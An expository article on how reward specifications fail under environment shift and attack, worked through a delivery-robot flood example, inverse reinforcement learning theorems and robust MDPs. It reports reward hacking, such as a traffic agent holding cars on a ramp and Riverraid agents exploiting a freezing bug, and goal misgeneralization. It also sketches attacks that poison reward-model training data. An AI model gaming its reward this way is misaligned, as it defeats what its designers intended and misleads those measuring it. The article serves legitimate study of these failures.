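# Reward specifications that degrade under environment shift and adversarial pressure

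## What a reward specification is and how it can fail in a new setting

A reward specification is the part of a learning or planning system that defines what counts as good. It assigns numbers to outcomes, such as a few points for each parcel delivered and a large loss for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, those numbers are the training procedure's only measure of success. Engineers write the specification by hand or fit it to data with particular conditions in mind, such as the streets on a map, the weather of a usual year, and users who mean no harm. These conditions are the specification's operating regime. A reward can work well throughout its regime and still produce the wrong behavior when conditions change or someone tries to make the system fail.

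### Rewards, returns and proxies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which models decisions made in sequence. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The system then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics of the MDP. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

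A good policy has a high expected return, meaning the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time *t* as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps after the first reward adds about 0.35 to the return. For a task with a definite end, such as a single delivery, $\gamma$ can equal 1, which makes the return the plain sum of the rewards.

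The reward in the formula is the number the system receives. Designers choose this proxy reward to stand in for the intended reward, which is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where the intended reward favored short commutes but the proxy measured average speed. Small policy networks let a car merge from the ramp onto the highway. Larger ones held it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy but does badly by the intended reward.

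Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three types. A proxy can give the right factors the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong quantity (speed instead of commuting time), or cover too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion into local streets. Only five of the nine flawed proxies they built lowered the intended reward, so a flawed proxy does not always do harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a definition consistent with this, under which a reward is misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the intended reward. Its values may be off by any amount if the order is the same, but an order that is correct in one setting can be wrong in another.

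### The flooded underpass

A delivery robot has to cross a railway line. The underpass takes 6 minutes and the bridge takes 9. The robot's proxy reward deducts 1 point per minute and has no term for water. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the underpass has a return of −6 and the bridge −9, so the proxy ranks the underpass first. The designers also prefer the underpass.

Then the underpass floods. If asked, the designers would subtract 100 points for driving through the water. The intended reward is now −6 − 100 = −106 for the underpass and still −9 for the bridge. The proxy reward is still −6 for the underpass and −9 for the bridge, so the robot drives into the water.

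The intended reward always included a penalty of 100 for water, but the penalty never applied while the underpass stayed dry, so no test on those streets could have exposed the gap between the proxy and the intended reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal criterion, due to Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the intended reward. With only these two routes to choose from, the robot's proxy is unhackable in dry weather and hackable after the flood, although its text is the same on both days. The criterion doesn't measure the harm, which in this case is 97 points.

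### Three faults and their repairs

An engineer who finds the robot standing in water cannot assume that the reward is at fault. If the reward has no penalty for entering water, the engineer has to rewrite it. A better camera would help the robot detect water but give it no reason to avoid it, and more training on flooded streets would teach it to cross them quickly.

Suppose instead that the reward does deduct 100 points for water, but relies on a detector that classifies muddy water as asphalt. The deduction never applies, and raising it to 1,000 changes nothing. The fault is in the perception system, which includes software as well as sensors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit among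 the causes of shifted data. Without a working detector, a deduction for water does little. A robot that cannot tell wet from dry still gets the highest expected reward by taking the underpass if floods occur on fewer than 3 percent of trips, because the expected deduction is then less than 100 × 0.03 = 3 points, the penalty for the extra time the bridge takes.

The policy may also fail when the reward and the detector both work. The robot trained only on dry days and learned to head for the underpass. A trained policy usually runs without using the reward, which shaped it during training, so a score of −106 can appear in the log without affecting the route. To fix this, the engineers have to change the training, for instance by adding flooded days. When such a policy stays competent but pursues a goal other than the rewarded one, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The *International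 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fetch a coin from a fixed place and still went there after researchers moved the coin.

| Fault | Return computed for the flooded underpass | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reward has no water term | −6 | The reward |
| The detector misses the water | −6 | The detector |
| The policy never learned to respond to water | −106 | The training |

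A log of scores can therefore identify an untrained policy, but it can't distinguish a reward that lacks a term from a detector that misses what it should detect. Distinguishing those two requires reading the reward's code or comparing the detector's output with what is on the street. Even when detection works, the car may not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty driverless Waymo car detected potentially untraversable flood water in April 2026 and proceeded at reduced speed.

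The faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly from it. For the robot, one repair can depend on another. Adding a water term to the reward changes its choice at once if it plans afresh before each trip by adding up the rewards along each route. If it runs a trained policy, the term has no effect until the robot has trained with it on wet streets.

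The research literature does not always make these distinctions. Pan and colleagues, for example, count studies of agents with a faulty sensor among the work on reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes a flawed reward, which calls for a new reward, from a loosely constrained environment, which calls for a bug fix or an explicit barrier. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues trained on the video game Riverraid are examples of the environment problem. They exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it collected reward for surviving without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* treats the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and constraints define a task together. The underpass example supports this, since a gate that closes in wet weather would keep the robot dry whichever fault it has.

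### What can shift

Wibowo and colleagues locate shifts by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

From left to right, these are the probabilities of starting in state *s*, observing *o* there, taking action *a*, arriving in state *s′*, and receiving reward *r*. A shift occurs only if at least one of the mechanisms behind these five factors changes.

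If the underpass is already flooded when the trip begins, the initial state has changed. If mud makes the wheels slip, so that the same motor command moves the robot less far, the dynamics have changed. A fogged camera changes the observations. The company might also compress the policy network to run on a cheaper chip, and if the rounding alters the robot's choices, Wibowo and colleagues call that a shift in policy implementation. Finally, the source of reward can change, so that the same event receives a different reward. In one of their experiments, the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 points to 1, while the penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The flooded underpass caused trouble because the reward mechanism stayed the same when the initial state changed.

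A shift can happen between training and use, during use, or both. Obstacles that have always moved by a fixed rule are part of the dynamics, so their movement counts as a shift only if the rule changes. Similarly, if an underpass flooded with every tide throughout training, the same tidal flooding when the robot is in use is not a shift.

Some evidence suggests that it matters which component of the environment changes. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world, changed one component at episode 250, and continued training. DQN recovered better from moving obstacles than from any other change, but for PPO the same change was the most harmful of the five. These are five runs in one toy environment, and the rankings may not carry over to a street. Still, they are a reason to doubt any claim of "robustness to shift" that doesn't name the component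 that changed.

Some shifts do not change the statistics of what the system observes. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" with probability 0.7, but that observation now always means it is on the right. A monitor that watched only the camera feed would detect no change until the agent moved and the image shifted in the wrong direction. A reward computed from that feed would credit the agent for being on the wrong side.

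Since engineers cannot test every shift, regulators and manufacturers also limit where a system may run. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the operational design domain (here shortened to operating domain) of an automated driving system (ADS) as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". These conditions may include weather, place and time of day. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the operating domain.

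A system can still have gaps inside its operating domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but a rare European sign is inside it even if the detector has seen too few pictures to learn that sign. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the limits on a whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned parts. Rewards have the same problem. If the robot's permit covers all weather but its reward suits only dry streets, the flooded underpass is within the operating domain but outside the operating regime.

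### What an adversary can reach

An adversary is a person or program that tries to make a system fail by acting on its surroundings, observations or reward. Unlike a natural change such as weather, an adversary may search for the term missing from a reward.

An adversary can interfere most directly by changing the environment. Someone who wants the robot in the water can block a drain or park a van across the bridge. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects attacks on the dynamics with robust MDPs, in which a planner prepares for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. Small disturbances add up along a path, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, and a system that trains against it then has nothing to learn. The adversary can also be another player. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*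 (2025) cites work on two-player contests in which an opponent whose policy was built to beat a well-trained player did so easily.

An attack on the observations changes the policy's input but not the environment itself, so the policy misidentifies the state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the attacker must be able to access the observation channel or infer what passes through it. The result resembles a failed detector, but it is harder to fix permanently because the attacker can study the new detector too.

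An attacker has two further options when the reward comes from a reward model, a trained network that scores outputs or behavior. Suppose the delivery company trains one on customers' comparisons of trip videos. An attacker could doctor the video of a wet trip so that it scores like a dry one, or add false comparisons to the training data so that the reward model learns to favor wet trips. Doctored inputs do harm only while the attacker has access to them, but corrupted training data makes the reward wrong for every policy later trained on it, even after the attacker has gone. A handwritten reward is also vulnerable if someone can alter the signal before it reaches the learner. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that induces a harmful policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

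### Fixing the reward or deriving it again

Suppose the engineers add the water term, repair the detector and retrain the robot. They could then freeze the reward, with penalties of 1 point per minute and 100 points for water, and use it in every city. But the water penalty was set relative to the value of a minute. If the robot starts to carry blood for transfusions and each minute of delay should lose 40 points, the flooded underpass is worth −340 and the bridge −360. The underpass is then the better route, but the frozen reward still scores the bridge higher.

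Deriving the reward again from new human judgments or evidence of the designers' intent could catch such a change. But in each new setting, it would also give an adversary another chance to tamper with the data and inputs within reach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sorts earlier responses to reward hacking into those that correct the reward, those that keep a fixed proxy and constrain the policy, and those that involve people. Its own method trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies. Each of these approaches makes some assumption about what should carry over to a new setting. It remains an open question when a reward written for one setting should stay fixed in the next and when its designers should derive it again.

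## Theorems on when a reward stays valid under new dynamics

A common argument for reusing a reward in a new setting is that the reward describes the task, while a policy describes only how to do it in one setting. The delivery robot's policy of heading for the underpass is no use in a wet city, but a reward that penalizes water can still train a better policy there.

The argument is closely linked to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward from an expert's behavior. Stuart Russell proposed IRL in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalized it in 2000. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) credit Ng and Russell with the idea that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better.

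Almost by definition, a system that plans well with the intended reward does what its designers want under any dynamics, as long as they still want the same things. But an IRL method returns some reward that fits the expert's behavior, and usually many rewards fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward partially identifiable when even infinite data leave several candidates. Whether a learned reward stays valid under new dynamics depends on how those candidates differ.

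### Potential shaping

Some candidates differ in a way that does no harm. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Potential shaping turns a reward *R* into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Engineers use it to speed up training, for instance by giving the robot a bonus for getting closer to the customer. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies. The core of the proof takes two lines. For any path that starts in state $s_0$, the new return is

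$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right]$$
$$\phantom{G'} = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential added at the end of each step cancels the potential subtracted at the start of the next, leaving only the potential of $s_0$. Every path from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, whatever the policy. The calculation uses no transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the result for all transition functions and all start-state distributions.

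The discount factor does matter, because the shaping terms cancel only if the shaping formula and the return use the same γ. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a world in which an agent can go straight to its destination or stop once on the way. Suppose the direct trip gives a reward of 1, while the detour gives 0 on its first leg and 1 on its second. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.9, so the direct trip is better. If the stop has a potential of 100, shaping adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the first leg and subtracts 100 from the second, so the rewards become 90 and −99. The detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9. But if the agent then discounts at 0.89, the shaped detour is worth 90 − 0.89 × 99 = 1.89, which is better than the direct trip, although under the original reward it is worth only 0.89. With a larger potential, a smaller change in γ would produce the same reversal.

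### S′-redistribution

Other candidate rewards agree with the intended one only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the underpass floods on 2 percent of trips and the robot cannot see the water until it is inside. The intended reward is −6 for a dry crossing and −106 for a wet one, which gives an expected reward of 0.98 × (−6) + 0.02 × (−106) = −8. A second reward deducts a flat 8 points for the underpass, wet or dry. The underpass therefore averages −8 under both rewards, compared with −9 for the bridge, so an expert would behave the same way with either, and a learner could not tell from that behavior which reward the expert has.

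In a city where the underpass floods on half of all trips, the underpass scores −56 under the intended reward but still scores −8 under the flat reward. A robot that learned the flat reward would keep choosing the underpass, as would one that had copied the expert's policy.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. One reward is an S′-redistribution of another if, for every state and action, both have the same expected value over next states:

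$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

The definition does not constrain the reward of an impossible transition. If the underpass had never flooded in the expert's city, a learner could have assigned any reward to a wet crossing.

Their Theorem 4.2 shows that such a reward can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the dynamics change. Given any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any real-valued function *L* of state and action, some S′-redistribution of the true reward under the old dynamics has expected value exactly *L*(*s*,*a*) under the new dynamics at every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

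The proof is a pair of linear equations. Suppose the flood risk rises from 2 to 5 percent, and let *d* and *w* be the rewards for a dry and a wet crossing. The intended reward now puts the underpass at −11, behind the bridge. To find a reward that fits the old behavior and yet puts the underpass at +1, solve

$$0.98\,d + 0.02\,w = -8, \qquad 0.95\,d + 0.05\,w = 1$$

The solution is *d* = −14 and *w* = 286, which gives the robot a large reward for finding water. A solution exists for any target value, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

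The theorem applies to any data that a learner could compute from the expert's expected returns for each action, including data from optimal experts and from the two standard models of experts who sometimes choose worse actions. It proves that a bad candidate exists, but not that a learning algorithm would select it. An algorithm biased toward simple rewards might never propose 286 points for a flood, but any guarantee of that would come from the bias rather than the data.

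### Two rewards that agree and then oppose each other

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe a case in which no extreme numbers are necessary. An agent moves on a square grid that wraps around, so that leaving by the right edge leads back in at the left. It can choose up, down, left or right. On a slippery floor, choosing right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other choices scatter in the same way. On a dry floor it goes exactly where it chooses. The two rewards depend only on the direction in which the agent really moves, and the following values fit the description:

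| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right earns 1 point on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Choosing left earns −1 under both, and choosing up or down earns 0. An expert with either reward still chooses right.

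On the dry floor, the agent can't move diagonally, and the second reward favors going left. If the expert's true reward was the first one and γ is 0.9, an agent that learned the second would get −1 point per step, for a return of −10. An agent that copied the expert's policy would go right and get +10. In this case the policy transfers better than the reward, contrary to the common argument.

### Small changes and changed start states

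Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to test whether a small change in the dynamics can do only a little damage. It ignores differences between two rewards that come from potential shaping, S′-redistribution or a change of scale, and rates the remaining difference from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rewards rank all policies the same way, at 1 they rank them in opposite order, and at about 0.5 they are nearly unrelated.

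Their sensitivity paper covers a learner that assumes slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor when interpreting the expert's behavior. For the standard models of expert behavior, however small the error, the learner cannot guarantee a reward within any fixed distance of the true one if that distance is below 0.5. Their longer paper covers a learner that gets both right but then uses the reward under different dynamics or a different discount factor. If the dynamics differ for even one state-action pair, rewards that fit the expert's behavior can be as far apart as the maximum distance of 1. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, if actions affect what happens next.

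These are worst cases, and they require large differences in reward. In the flood example, the wet and dry rewards had to differ by 300 points for a rise of 3 percentage points in flood risk to move the value of the underpass from −8 to +1. For a rise of 0.3 percentage points, they would have to differ by 3,000. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it does not discount such rewards. If the learner knew that the rewards for a wet and a dry crossing never differ by more than 200 points, a rise of 0.3 percentage points could change the expected value by at most 200 × 0.003 = 0.6. The results therefore rule out a guarantee for learners that know nothing about the size of the reward, but leave one possible for learners that know something about it.

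A changed start state is much less of a problem. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that, if the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. These operations depend on the dynamics and the discount factor but not on where the agent starts, so two rewards that rank all policies alike from one set of start states also do so from any other.

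The assumption about reachable states is essential. The robot's first flood changed only the start state, yet its reward failed. The theorem did not apply because no trip on dry streets could reach a wet state.

### Comparisons and state-only rewards

One way to get a reward that transfers is to collect data that rule out more candidate rewards. Skalse and colleagues study people's comparisons of short stretches of behavior, assuming that people make more mistakes when two stretches are close in value. With unlimited comparisons and a known pattern of mistakes, the data determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Customers' comparisons of wet and dry crossings would reveal the 100-point gap and rule out the flat reward. Comparisons without mistakes are less informative because they can show that dry is better than wet, but not always by how much. Neither kind of comparison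 helps determine the reward of transitions that never occur.

Another way is to restrict the form of the reward, as Justin Fu and colleagues did in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a network to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's and derives a reward from the network's output. The aim is to learn a disentangled reward. As Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) restate it in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learned reward is disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. AIRL splits the network's output into a reward term and a shaping term of the form γ*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*), which is meant to absorb any potential shaping. To disentangle the reward, it makes the reward term depend only on the current state.

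The restriction helps because of how actions enter the problem. Suppose the true reward also depends only on the state. Any error *b*(*s*) in the learned reward must then satisfy, for some function *f* and for every action *a*,

$$b(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,f(s') - f(s)$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of *f* at the next state must be the same for every action. If the actions lead to sufficiently different next states, this is possible only when *f* is constant, and the error is then constant too. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to the reward adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it does not change any decision.

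Several research groups have found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training rather than to the method itself. Their condition for a disentangled reward is that **P** − *I* has rank |*S*| − 1, where **P** is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, *I* is the identity matrix and |*S*| is the number of states. Since a learner rarely knows **P**, they draw it at random with no preference for any set of probabilities. They then use random matrix theory to show that in large state spaces exactly one singular value of **P** − *I* is 0 and the others lie close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. They also propose one learning algorithm for recovering the reward and another for using it.

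An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that the rank condition is too weak to support this conclusion. Their world has two states and two actions, and the expert earns a point whenever it is in state 1. Whatever the action, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 and state 1 with probability 0.25. The rows of **P** − *I* are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). One is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1, which equals |*S*| − 1 and satisfies the condition. Yet every state-only reward fits the expert's behavior, including the true reward with its sign reversed. In a new world where the agent can leave state 1, an agent trained on the reversed reward would learn to do so. The condition fails because **P** averages over the expert's actions, so it does not show whether the actions make any difference.

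### Experts observed under several dynamics

If one city cannot distinguish the candidates, a second one may. Suppose a learner watches experts in a city where the underpass floods on 2 percent of trips and in another where it floods on 50 percent. Suppose also that it knows the bridge is worth −9 and can work out from how often the experts choose each route that the underpass is worth −8 in the first city and −56 in the second. It then has two equations,

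$$0.98\,d + 0.02\,w = -8, \qquad 0.5\,d + 0.5\,w = -56$$

and their only solution is the intended reward, *d* = −6 and *w* = −106. The equations that produced a disastrous reward in the proof of Theorem 4.2 now rule it out.

In practice the learner has a finite number of demonstrations and can only roughly estimate these values. If each estimate were off by up to 0.1 points, the estimated gap between wet and dry could be off by 0.2/0.48, or about 0.4 points. If the two cities instead flooded on 2 and 3 percent of trips, the error could reach 0.2/0.01 = 20 points. The two dynamics therefore have to differ by a good margin for the estimated gap to be accurate.

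Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a general result. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the policy it produces falls short of the best possible by at most ε, as measured by the expert's true reward. Their experts receive a bonus for varied behavior, so they try every action now and then. The rewards have a limited size and depend on the state and action but not on the next state. For two experts with the same reward and different dynamics, the learned reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

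$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ bounds how far either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. The angle $\theta_2$ measures how differently the two dynamics constrain the reward. When $\theta_2$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

Earlier work required only that the angle be nonzero, which is enough if the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it is not enough otherwise by adding a second expert, whose actions have very little effect, to their two-state world. The angle is then positive, but the reversed reward still fits both experts almost perfectly.

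They also tested the result on a grid with wind. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner saw between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. The wind's strength was the probability, between 0.01 and 1, that it pushed an expert one extra cell. When the experts' winds were stronger, the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

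The guarantee is loose. For the most common type of bonus, the bound includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million, so the guarantee is useful only if the experts are almost exactly optimal under the learned reward.

A single expert is enough when the new dynamics are close to the old. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss then stays below a bound that shrinks as the two dynamics approach each other, down to a floor set by the learner's error. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results on small changes because the bound grows with the size of the rewards the learner considers and measures lost reward, whereas the STARC distance does not depend on scale.

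### What remains true of a handwritten reward

Theorem 4.2, the STARC results and the guarantees for AIRL and for several experts all concern rewards that a learner infers from data. A handwritten reward is already known, so there is no need to choose among candidates. If it matches the intended reward on every transition, including those that have not yet happened, new dynamics require a new policy but not a new reward. Engineers can also add bonuses by potential shaping, which remain valid under new dynamics but have to be recomputed if the discount factor changes.

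The theorems about which rewards agree apply to any pair of rewards, however they were produced, and they reveal a mistake that is easy to make when writing a reward by hand. An engineer who knows that the underpass floods on 2 percent of trips might deduct a flat 8 points for using it, to save the cost of a water detector. In the home city, this reward ranks every choice of route as the intended reward does, so comparing routes there could not reveal a problem. But the 8 points depend on the local flood rate, whereas separate deductions of 1 point per minute and 100 points for water stay correct when that rate changes. A term that scores an outcome directly can carry over to new dynamics, but a term that scores an average is correct only if the probabilities used to calculate it still hold.

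Many handwritten rewards are also partly learned. Engineers often adjust the numbers in a reward until the robot behaves well in tests, so they are choosing the reward by the behavior it produces under one set of dynamics. Several settings of the numbers may pass the same tests but produce different behavior under other dynamics. To address this, inverse reward design treats the written reward only as evidence of the intended one, and worst-case planning prepares for several candidate rewards at once.

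All these theorems assume that the intended reward stays the same. If it changes, for example because the robot starts carrying blood, even a reward that transfers perfectly to new dynamics needs new numerical values.

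## Robust Markov decision processes and uncertain rewards

Separate deductions for time and water stay correct in every city, but a robot that plans with them still needs to know how often the underpass floods. In a new city, its engineers may have only a rough idea. A robust MDP replaces the one known set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics that the designers consider possible. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

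$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy π under the dynamics *P*. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, but the modern theory comes mainly from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the problem as a game in which the planner first commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then chooses the dynamics that give that policy the lowest expected return.

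Suppose the engineers believe that the underpass floods on between 2 and 50 percent of trips. The underpass is then worth between −8 and −56, while the bridge guarantees −9, so the robust planner takes the bridge. If the true rate is 2 percent, the planner scores 1 point less per trip than it would have by taking the underpass.

### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Longer trips are harder to plan because the worst case depends on which combinations of bad conditions the set allows. Suppose the robot passes two underpasses, each with a flood rate between 2 and 50 percent. If the adversary can choose the two rates separately, the possible pairs fill a rectangle, and researchers call the set rectangular. If the same rainfall drives both rates, they rise and fall together, and the pairs form only a line across the rectangle.

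In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state. In an sa-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each pair of state and action. Either way, the planner can work on one state at a time. Let *v*(*s*) be the highest return that any policy can guarantee from state *s*. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

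For each way of mixing the actions at *s*, the planner finds the worst probabilities for the next state, then chooses the mix with the best worst case. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary's choice for one action does not limit its choices for the others, so the planner can compare actions one by one and never needs to randomize. The planner may need to randomize in an s-rectangular set.

To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for *v*, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth. For s-rectangular sets, the solution gives an optimal policy if the set is also closed and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of its members).

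Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. The best policy may also depend on history, because early events can reveal which dynamics the adversary chose. The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward, discount factor and starting distribution only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, or becomes s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added.

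The standard robust Markov decision process lets an adversary vary the dynamics but keeps the reward fixed. For example, the adversary can change how often an underpass floods, but not the penalty for a flood.

### When the reward is uncertain

Now suppose that the dynamics are known and the reward could be any member of a set. Grand-Clément finds this problem easier, because the return is linear in the reward:

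$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

The quantity $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. The return is not linear in the dynamics, because a change to a transition probability affects which states follow and can affect the return again each time the policy revisits the same state and action.

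With a finite list of candidate rewards, the planner can solve a linear program, for which fast standard software exists. The planner chooses visit counts to maximize a number *t*, subject to the return under every candidate being at least *t*. A similar program works when linear inequalities define the set of rewards. Neither program requires rectangularity, so a single unknown quantity can change the rewards of many states together.

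Optimal policies may have to randomize when rewards are uncertain. For example, in a world with one state and two actions, the planner may know that one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but not which is which. Always taking the same action might earn nothing forever, while choosing each action with probability 0.5 earns an average of 0.5 per step in either case.

The best policy can also depend on where the system starts. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, only the first reward counts, and it depends on an unknown number *t* between 0 and 1. In the first state, the better action pays 1 − *t*. In the second state, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays 2*t* − 1. An agent that always starts in the second state should play safe, since the risky action could lose a point. But if both starts are equally likely, it should take the risky action half the time in the second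 state. Its average reward is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2t-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

whatever *t* is, whereas always playing safe would guarantee only 0. The risky action pays well exactly when the first state pays badly, so it works as insurance, but only for an agent that might have started in the first state.

A new setting often changes both the dynamics and the reward. Calculating the expected reward then means multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Even with an s-rectangular uncertainty set, evaluating a single policy is NP-hard in general. It is tractable if the set is also convex and rewards do not depend on the next state, or if the adversary chooses every reward and every probability distribution separately for each state and action.

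### Max-min and minimax regret

Max-min is one sensible way to plan for an uncertain reward, but there are others. Suppose action A earns 10 points in the old regime and 0 in the new one, while B earns 4 in both. Max-min selects B, because no choice guarantees more than 4 points.

Minimax regret instead measures how far a choice falls short of the best choice for the regime that holds. A policy that takes A with probability *x* earns 4 + 6*x* in the old regime, where the best choice earns 10, so its regret is 6 − 6*x*. In the new regime, it earns 4 − 4*x* and the best choice earns 4, so its regret is 4*x*. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 0.6.

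| Choice | Old regime | New regime | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 7.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If the system may not randomize, minimax regret picks A and max-min still picks B.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \max_{r}\ \big(r \cdot g - r \cdot f\big)$$

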